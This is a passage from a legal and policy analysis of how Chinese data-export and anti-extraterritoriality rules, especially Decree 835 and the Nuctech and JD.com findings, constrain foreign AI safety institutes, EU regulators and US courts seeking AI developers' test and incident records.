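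Bessent also said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would raise few problems under the blocking rules, because officials can explain how they test models for hacking skills without handing over a company's scores. But it would not give CAISI access to the internal records of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

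The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November added little detail. President Trump said that he and President Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's Russian-language report says Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the main result as an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. He called some Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview.

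It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. On 24 November, a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the round as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Contacts with the UK, the EU and Singapore

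No public arrangement appears to let the British, European or Singaporean institutes obtain test records or incident data from Chinese developers. Singapore and the CAC began a digital policy dialogue in June 2024, and in August 2024 the European Commission and China opened a mechanism to help European companies export non-personal data from China. Both involve officials who understand China's export rules, so they would be sensible places to raise the question of AI safety records, but neither was set up to answer an institute's requests.

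A worsening dispute over investigations is also an obstacle to an agreement with the EU. According to Xinhua, China's Ministry of Justice declared two of the European Commission's inquiries into Chinese companies improper, one in May 2026 and one in August. A Chinese official might hesitate to promise the AI Office regular access to company files while another ministry was forbidding companies to help the Commission.

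### The terms an agreement would need

The audit deal is a useful starting point for drafting an AI agreement. The table compares the deal's known terms with the issues such an agreement would have to address under Articles 36 and 41.

| Term | Audit agreement of 2022 | What an AI agreement would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | PCAOB on one side; CSRC and finance ministry on the other | Which Chinese office can approve transfers under both articles |
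| Data | Complete working papers, with special handling of personal information | Which test and incident records are included, and which are excluded |
| Use | Inspections and investigations that can lead to penalties | Whether regulators, police or intelligence services may see the records |
| Reciprocity | According to the CSRC, each side may inspect relevant audit firms in the other's territory | What China may request about foreign models |

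#### Contact points

The agreement should name one Chinese office and make its approval sufficient for both articles. Otherwise a developer could obtain the CAC's permission and still worry about the police or the industry ministry. Several bodies might have to sign the agreement, or the State Council could designate one office to act for them all, much as the Review Office acts for several authorities in criminal cases. The agreement should also set a deadline for answers and require the office to give reasons for a refusal. It should cover successors to the foreign institutes, since the American and British governments have both renamed theirs.

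The two governments could use the same agreement to settle whether the institute is a law enforcement body. If China agreed that it was not one for the exchanges the agreement covered, developers would need to consider only the ordinary export procedures. If China did not agree, the agreement could leave the question open and still provide the approval.

#### Categories of data

Test scores and descriptions of methods would be easiest to approve in advance. Full transcripts of a model attacking a computer network are more sensitive because they might contain working attacks. The Chinese office would probably want to review them one by one. For incident logs, the developer could remove personal information in China first, or let the institute's staff read the logs without copying them. Viewing a file from abroad probably counts as receiving it, so the approval would have to mention remote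 viewing.

Unpublished weights would be the hardest to include in an agreement. A foreign AI safety institute could instead send its tests to a laboratory in China, which would run them on the model and return the scores. The institute would then need a way to verify that the laboratory had used the right model and reported every result.

An agreement could ease transfers of personal information more than transfers of other data. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets companies export personal information under the conditions in a treaty or agreement that China has joined. Suitable terms could therefore replace the standard contract, which a foreign government is unlikely to sign. They might not remove the separate duty to obtain users' consent, so the agreement should address consent expressly.

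#### Limits on use

China would want to know who else could read the records. A promise by CAISI to use them only for safety research would mean little if the Commerce Department's export control investigators could read them too. The agreement would have to bar such sharing without Chinese consent and specify where the institute would store the records and who could open them. It should also cover emergencies. No government would agree to withhold incident records from the police if they revealed that someone was about to attack a hospital, but a government could promise to inform the Chinese office as soon as it had warned the police.

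Singapore's centre could accept this limit more easily than the AI Office, which is supposed to punish breaches and could hardly promise to ignore evidence of them. The EU and China might have to agree that the Commission could use some records for enforcement, as China agreed the PCAOB could.

#### Reciprocity

If CAISI could ask for DeepSeek's test results, China would expect to be able to ask for OpenAI's. American developers might refuse, and the US government might not want China to learn how well a model can break into networks. The two sides could start with information each can get without compulsion, such as summaries of serious incidents or results on released models.

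The two governments could base a first exchange on the PCAOB's trial inspections of autumn 2022. Each side would choose one open-weight model from the other country and request the developer's unpublished safety scores. Each side could then rerun some of the tests on its own computers and check whether the scores matched before asking for anything more sensitive.

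## When the foreign authority can compel an answer

A developer that receives a binding order with a deadline cannot wait for two governments to negotiate an agreement. It may break Chinese law by obeying the order, or face punishment from the foreign authority for refusing. CAISI and the British, Korean and Singaporean institutes can only ask for information, so they cannot put a developer in this position. The EU AI Office can, because the European Commission may fine a model provider that withholds information. A foreign court can too, if someone sues the developer and demands its records.

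No Chinese developer appears to have faced this choice publicly over AI safety. The closest cases are two subsidy investigations in which the Commission demanded information from Chinese companies and China's Ministry of Justice forbade anyone to help. The ministry acted under Decree 835, the State Council's regulations of April 2026 on improper extraterritorial jurisdiction.

### How Decree 835 works

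Under Article 6 of the decree, the Ministry of Justice works with other departments to identify improper foreign measures. It may investigate and consult outsiders. Reed Smith lists what it must consider:

- whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations;
- whether the conduct in question has an appropriate connection with the foreign state;
- whether the measure harms China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the lawful rights of its citizens and organisations;
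- any other relevant factor.

The last item gives the ministry broad discretion. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* notes that the decree gives no examples of improper measures, so companies have to learn what counts as improper from the ministry's decisions.

The ministry may then announce its finding. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers at Global Law Office, stresses the word "may", because the government can decide that a measure is improper and still choose not to announce it. Once the ministry announces its finding, nobody may carry out the measure or help others to do so. Officials can inspect the premises of anyone they suspect of either and copy documents there.

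A Chinese company that needs to comply with the foreign measure can ask the ministry for an exemption. Zheng, Ying and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun advise applicants to specify the acts they need to perform and explain how complying and refusing would each affect their business. If the ministry agrees, the company may comply within the limits the ministry sets. The exemption is for Chinese citizens and organisations, so a developer's foreign subsidiary might need its Chinese parent to apply.

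#### Penalties and civil claims

If a company ignores an announcement, officials can first summon it for a talk and order it to correct its conduct. Under Article 13, the ministry can also issue a prohibition order to that company. According to CTILS, administrative penalties follow only if the company then breaches that order. They include fines, exclusion from government procurement, and restrictions on trade, travel and cross-border data transfers. Article 18 adds criminal liability if the conduct is a crime under another law.

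Some lawyers use "prohibition order" more loosely. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* applies the term to the ministry's announcement about Nuctech, the Chinese maker of security scanners. But that announcement cites Articles 3 and 6 of the decree, not Article 13, which supports CTILS's distinction.

The staged approach suits a bank that has frozen a customer's account, because the bank can unfreeze it after a warning. It works less well for a developer that has already emailed its test results to Brussels, because it can't undo the transfer. To punish that transfer, officials would probably use the Data Security Law, which allows a fine for a first breach.

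Even without a prohibition order, Article 14 lets Chinese citizens and organisations seek compensation in a Chinese court from anyone who harms them by carrying out or assisting an improper measure. Suppose the ministry announced that an AI Office request was improper, and a developer answered it anyway with records that exposed a Chinese cloud company's security failures. The cloud company could sue the developer for its losses.

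#### The list of malicious entities

Article 8 targets foreigners who promote or take part in an improper measure. Departments of the State Council can put them on a "malicious entity list", refuse them entry, freeze their assets in China and forbid people in China to do business with them or give them data. The restrictions can extend to organisations that a listed person controls or helps to run. Article 7 allows countermeasures against the foreign state itself.

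CTILS expects the list to contain mainly politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers, and generally not businesses. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) suggests the list could also include law firms, accountants and IT contractors that collect or translate Chinese data for EU investigators. If so, a private laboratory that tests Chinese models for the AI Office would be at some risk of being listed. A listing could stop every developer in China from giving the laboratory data, even for unrelated work.

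### How a ban under the decree differs from Article 36

Article 36 requires approval for each transfer, unless officials have approved a whole category of transfers. The decree has no effect on a foreign request until the Ministry of Justice announces that a particular measure is improper. The ban then applies to everyone at once.

| | Article 36 | Decree 835 |
|---|---|---|
| When the ban begins | Automatically, without an official decision | When the Ministry of Justice announces that a named foreign measure is improper |
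| What it covers | Giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body | Any act that carries out the measure or assists it |
| How to answer lawfully | Approval from an unnamed "competent authority" | Exemption from the Ministry of Justice |
| Administrative penalty | Possible for a first breach | After breach of an order addressed to the company |

The decree therefore covers some conduct that Article 36 may not. An engineer who answers an investigator's questions from memory may not have provided stored data, but has probably assisted the investigation. The same is true of a contractor who helps foreign inspectors search a server in Singapore.

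Article 19 of the decree gives priority to the laws on data security or judicial assistance where they overlap with the decree, according to Zheng and colleagues. An exemption from the decree would therefore probably not replace approval under Article 36, and a developer might need both. The exemption may be easier to apply for, because the decree at least names the office that grants it.

### Nuctech and the mailboxes in China

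The Nuctech dispute began in 2024, two years before the decree. The Commission suspected that Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries had benefited from foreign subsidies that distorted competition in the EU, so it ordered an inspection under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a 2022 law that lets it investigate support from non-EU governments. The General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024) describes what followed.

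Inspectors visited the subsidiaries from 23 to 26 April 2024 and asked for the contents of several employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries replied that these employees were Chinese citizens and that their email was on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission told the subsidiaries to preserve the mailboxes. On 8 May it urged them to hand over the data as soon as possible, and at the latest when the inspection resumed. It later set the resumption for 27 May. On 29 May the subsidiaries asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the inspection decision and, until it ruled, to suspend both the decision and the demands for data.

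The subsidiaries argued that international law did not let the Commission extend its investigation to documents in China. They also pointed out that the regulation gives inspectors access only to information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". They said that obeying would force the group to break both blocking rules (Articles 36 and 41), the Data Security Law's provision on exporting important data (Article 31), and Article 28 of the state secrets law. A breach of the state secrets law can lead to up to seven years in prison.

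#### The court's reasons

The court's president refused to suspend the inspection on 12 August 2024. EU law applies to conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU, wherever the conduct takes place, so in the president's view the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU. Otherwise, companies could defeat an investigation by storing their data abroad. Nuctech's subsidiaries had also not explained why they could not open the mailboxes from laptops connected to the Chinese servers, or why Chinese law applied to them when they were European companies.

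The president's analysis of the Chinese provisions is the most useful part of the order for an AI developer. Each provision forbade disclosure only without prior approval, but the subsidiaries had not shown that anyone in the group had applied for approval and been refused. They also had not suggested another way to provide the information or shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets. Most of the administrative penalties were fines, which EU courts normally regard as harm that money can repair later.

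This reasoning assumes that a company can get an answer from a Chinese authority. For data requests outside criminal cases, a company may struggle even to find an office that will accept its application. Nuctech's position would still have been stronger with a letter showing that it had tried to apply.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the refusal on 21 March 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) explains that the court again treated Chinese fines as financial harm. The court found the threats of suspended business, lost licences and criminal punishment either unsupported by concrete evidence or too uncertain.

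Both decisions concerned only whether to suspend the inspection while the main case continued. The General Court's president expressly left open for the main case whether the Commission can lawfully require EU subsidiaries to give it access to their foreign parent's email accounts. A New York University blog post by Junck, Simon and colleagues overstates the outcome by describing the case as holding that it can.

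#### The hearing of April 2026

The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. VBB, the law firm that represents Nuctech, says in *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) that 21 mailboxes were in dispute and that Nuctech had archived them in China before it had any reason to expect an investigation. The judges had to consider whether mailboxes on a parent company's servers were "accessible" to its European subsidiaries.

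Nuctech defended companies' freedom to organise their own IT systems, and the Commission's lawyers replied that companies active in Europe must follow its rules (Crofts, 2026, *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*). Nuctech also told the judges that EU officials had made it hand over digital information "under duress", at the risk of breaking China's data security law (MLex, *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid*).

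It is unclear whether that information included any of the 21 mailboxes. If data stored in China did reach the Commission without approval, the transfer would be one of the few publicly known ones that Article 36 might cover. No Chinese authority appears to have punished Nuctech for it. A month after the hearing, the Ministry of Justice sided with the company against the Commission.

### The Ministry of Justice finding of May 2026

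The Commission opened an in-depth investigation of Nuctech on 11 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Unfair foreign subsidies*. On 15 May 2026, the Ministry of Justice announced that the EU's cross-border investigative actions against Chinese entities in the case were improper, and that nobody could carry them out or assist with them. This was the first use of Decree 835, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified"* (2026).

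The ministry's spokesperson said the EU had arbitrarily demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China, in violation of international law. The Commerce Ministry added that the Commission had compelled Chinese banks to cooperate, a complaint Ma also reports in *Beijing slams 'abuse of unilateral tools' in legal blockade against EU probe*. Simmons & Simmons write that the announcement also referred to China's data security rules, but the announcement and answers that Geopolitechs translates do not mention them.

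The announcement is narrower than some commentary suggests. It applies to investigative actions against Chinese entities in one named case, and does not declare the whole Foreign Subsidies Regulation improper. But it applies to everyone who might help with those actions. Squire Patton Boggs reads it as aimed mainly at third parties whose cooperation the Commission needs, since the Commission is unlikely to retreat. A Chinese bank with records of loans to Nuctech would be one example.

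According to Geopolitechs, the announcement also helps Nuctech in court, because the company can now show that its government has forbidden it to comply. That would answer part of the General Court's criticism in 2024. But the decree allows exemptions, so the judges could again ask whether Nuctech had applied for one.

The Commission has continued earlier investigations when Chinese law prevented it from getting information. Geopolitechs describes an investigation of coated paper in 2010 and 2011 in which Chinese banks withheld loan records because of confidentiality rules. The Commission replaced the missing figures with higher interest rates from elsewhere, including Taiwan, and concluded that the loans were subsidies. The Chinese companies sued and lost. In 2023 the General Court upheld a similar approach in a case about glass fibre fabrics. A company that obeys a Chinese ban may therefore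 avoid penalties in China but lose its case in Europe, because the Commission makes unfavourable assumptions about the missing information.

By mid-June 2026 the General Court had not ruled on the main case.

### The JD.com finding of August 2026

The second case concerned JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that had offered $2.5 billion for Ceconomy, the German owner of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. In May 2026 the Commission opened a full investigation into whether Chinese subsidies had supported the bid. On 19 August the Ministry of Justice found the Commission's cross-border investigation improper and forbade anyone to comply with or assist it, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026).

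The ministry gave almost the same reason as in May. According to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026), the ministry complained that the EU had demanded "extensive and unnecessary information located in China" from Chinese entities. It called on the EU to stop abusing the regulation and threatened countermeasures if the EU continued.

JD.com had more to lose from a ban than Nuctech, which was resisting an inspection, because JD.com needed the Commission's clearance to complete its purchase. A company in that position may want to hand over the information its government is trying to protect, and the exemption in Article 6 seems designed for such conflicts. Neither the ministry nor JD.com appears to have said publicly whether the company applied for an exemption.

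The two findings suggest that the ministry objects most strongly to broad demands for information located in China. They do not show how it would treat a narrow request, because it described both sets of demands as excessive.

### What this means for an AI Act request

Neither announcement covers the AI Act, and the ministry does not appear to have made a finding about it. A Chinese developer that receives an information request from the AI Office therefore has to consider Article 36 first. The decree would matter only if the ministry later named the request, or a wider group of requests, as an improper measure.

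#### Where the reasoning carries over

Most of the General Court's reasons would apply to a developer that offers its model in the EU. The developer chose to enter that market, and the court would be reluctant to let it avoid the rules by keeping its records in Hangzhou. A court would also want to know whether the developer had asked for Chinese approval. Simmons & Simmons expect the final Nuctech judgment to affect other fields in which the Commission investigates remotely, possibly including AI law.

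The Chinese ministry could also repeat its main objection if the AI Office demanded every internal message about a model's training. The AI Office would be asking a Chinese company for a large amount of information in China, much as the Commission did with Nuctech.

#### Where it does not

The ministry must consider whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, so it should find a narrow safety request harder to call improper than a subsidy investigation. If the AI Office asks how a developer stops European users from getting help with a cyberattack, the question has an obvious connection with the EU and concerns a product on sale there. In a subsidy investigation, officials ask about Chinese loans and tax policy, which Beijing regards as its own business.

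The developer might also have a better excuse than Nuctech did. The General Court asked why Chinese law should bind companies in Warsaw and Rotterdam. But an AI Act request for information goes to the model provider, and if that provider is a company in Hangzhou, Article 36 of China's Data Security Law plainly applies to it. The court also stressed that Nuctech's staff used the mailboxes for their daily work in the EU. Engineers who test a model in Hangzhou may never deal with Europe, though the court could still rely on the model's effects in the EU.

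Some of the records may already be in Europe. The AI Act requires many non-EU providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for the AI Office. Article 36 does not obviously cover that copy, since it is no longer stored in China. But the developer sends the documentation knowing that a regulator may ask for it, and some Chinese lawyers take the strict view that the developer needs approval before sending it.

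The consequences of refusing also differ. In subsidy cases, the Commission can fill gaps in the evidence with unfavourable assumptions. The AI Act does not appear to contain a similar rule, but the Commission can fine the provider or restrict its model in the EU. If the weights are public, the AI Office can also test the model itself, so it relies less on the developer's records. A developer with no office or assets in Europe might risk a fine that the Commission would struggle to collect, but it could still lose European customers.

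#### Answering the AI Office

If the AI Office gives a developer in Hangzhou four weeks to provide its internal test results and a description of its safeguards, the developer should apply for Chinese approval at once and send the AI Office proof of the application. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* similarly says the 2024 order suggests that companies may need to seek exemptions in China or risk sanctions.

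In the meantime, the developer can ask for more time and suggest alternatives, such as repeating the tests on servers in Europe if the weights are already public. The General Court criticised Nuctech's subsidiaries for offering no alternative, so even a rejected proposal could help later. If the Chinese authority refuses permission, the developer should ask for the refusal in writing. These steps don't guarantee that the Commission will excuse the missing answers, but they would give a European court the evidence that was missing in 2024.

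### How American courts treat Chinese law

CAISI cannot compel a developer to answer, but an American court can if it has jurisdiction over the company. The family of someone harmed by a Chinese chatbot might sue its developer in California and demand the same incident logs that CAISI could only request.

The leading US case is still *Aérospatiale*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1987. An aircraft built by the French company had crashed in Iowa, and the plaintiffs wanted design documents held in France. The company replied that French law made it a crime to hand them over except through official channels. The court held that the plaintiffs did not have to try the Hague Evidence Convention first and that the French statute did not take away an American court's power to order disclosure.

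Under the court's ruling, judges must still take foreign law into account by weighing the interests of both countries. They consider, among other things, how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information originated and whether the plaintiffs could get it another way. According to Geopolitechs, American courts have overwhelmingly favoured disclosure in practice. They are still somewhat more receptive than EU courts to arguments based on foreign law, in its view, because American judges sometimes discuss the conflict between the two countries' interests seriously.

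#### The dispute over Article 13

Two American rulings avoided much of this conflict by finding that China's Personal Information Protection Law allowed the disclosure. Article 13(3) of that law lets a company handle personal information without consent when necessary to perform "statutory duties or obligations". In *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* (2022), a magistrate judge noted that the provision's text does not limit these duties to ones under Chinese law, and concluded that it also covered duties under American law, including an order to disclose evidence. In *Owen v. Elastos Foundation* (2023), a district judge followed that reasoning.

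Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* argues that both rulings were wrong because Article 13(3) is an exception only to the law's consent requirements. Article 41, which specifically covers foreign courts and law enforcement bodies, requires a Chinese authority's approval and does not mention consent, so the exception does not apply to it. The post accepts that Article 13(3) can apply to evidence, since Chinese courts have used it when Chinese procedural law required a party to produce personal information, but argues that a foreign court's order does not have the same effect.

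This criticism is convincing as a reading of the text, because if any foreign legal duty removed the need for approval, Article 41 would have little effect in the cases it was written for. A guide to the law edited by Yang Heqing, an official of the legislature's law commission, also says that the competent Chinese authorities should handle foreign requests.

The blog also questions the argument that documents given to the opposing party fall outside the ban, because parties usually seek evidence to show it to a court. Even if the argument succeeded, the law's ordinary conditions for sending personal information abroad would still apply.

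It proposes that American courts try the Hague Evidence Convention first, since China and the United States are both parties. That could work for the lawsuit over the chatbot, although the plaintiffs would have to rely on a Chinese court to collect the evidence.

Correcting the mistake about Article 13 might not change the result. A judge who accepted that Article 41 forbade disclosure would still have to weigh the two countries' interests under *Aérospatiale*, and could order the developer to hand over the logs anyway. But the judge would then have to acknowledge that the order required the developer to break Chinese law.

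### Whether the measures are defensive

The Chinese government presents its measures as a response to foreign overreach. The Ministry of Justice says they protect China's sovereignty and the rights of its citizens and companies. Supporters quoted by Geopolitechs argue that if China had said nothing about Nuctech, it would have accepted that the EU could use its own laws to get data from servers in China. They consider this especially serious because Nuctech supplies scanners to airports and customs authorities in many countries.

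Supporters also argue that foreign demands leave Chinese companies with no safe option. Yang Chengyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes in *Don't let 'extraterritorial jurisdiction' undermine China-EU economic and trade cooperation* (People's Daily Online, 2026) that companies risk breaking the Data Security Law if they comply, and face fines or exclusion from the EU market if they refuse. Yang adds that Europeans should understand the complaint, because foreign long-arm jurisdiction has hurt their own companies and the EU has taken countermeasures against it. This is a fair point, since the EU and some of its member states also have blocking statutes.

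China is partly responsible for this conflict, however. Chinese authorities could resolve it for a company by approving the transfer, or by naming an office to decide such applications quickly. An announcement forbidding cooperation may strengthen the government's bargaining position, but the company still faces the foreign penalty unless the ministry grants an exemption.

The General Court objects that companies controlled from outside the EU would have an unfair advantage over European competitors if they could keep their records from investigators by storing them in their home countries. Foreign law firms worry more about the burden on private companies. White & Case warns that a foreign company may no longer be able to rely on a foreign legal duty as a reason to suspend business with a Chinese partner. A company that follows its own country's law could then lose a lawsuit in China.

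On 30 November 2026, the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the US Trade Representative also issued a business advisory criticising certain laws and regulations that China had introduced that year. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes US business advisory on China* (2026) reports the Commerce Ministry's reply but does not identify the laws. Decree 835 was among the most prominent measures of the year, so the advisory may well have covered it.

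The ministry called the measures "defensive in nature" and said they did not target any country. It argued that they followed international practice, that companies obeying the law had nothing to worry about, and that American sanctions and export controls were the real source of business risk. It also cited a survey in which 92% of American companies said their operations in China were profitable. That figure is weak evidence about the new laws, because a profitable company can still fear contradictory orders from two governments.

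"Defensive" is a reasonable description of how China has used the decree against the EU so far. In both cases, the Commission first demanded information located in China, and the ministry responded by forbidding people to help. The ministry does not appear to have put anyone on the malicious entity list over either case.

But the decree also allows China to punish foreigners for acts outside China, and in Article 4 China asserts its own right to act beyond its borders when conduct has an appropriate connection with the country. If Chinese regulators used that right to demand OpenAI's records of how people in China had used its models, they would be making the kind of demand that the Ministry of Justice condemned in the Nuctech case.
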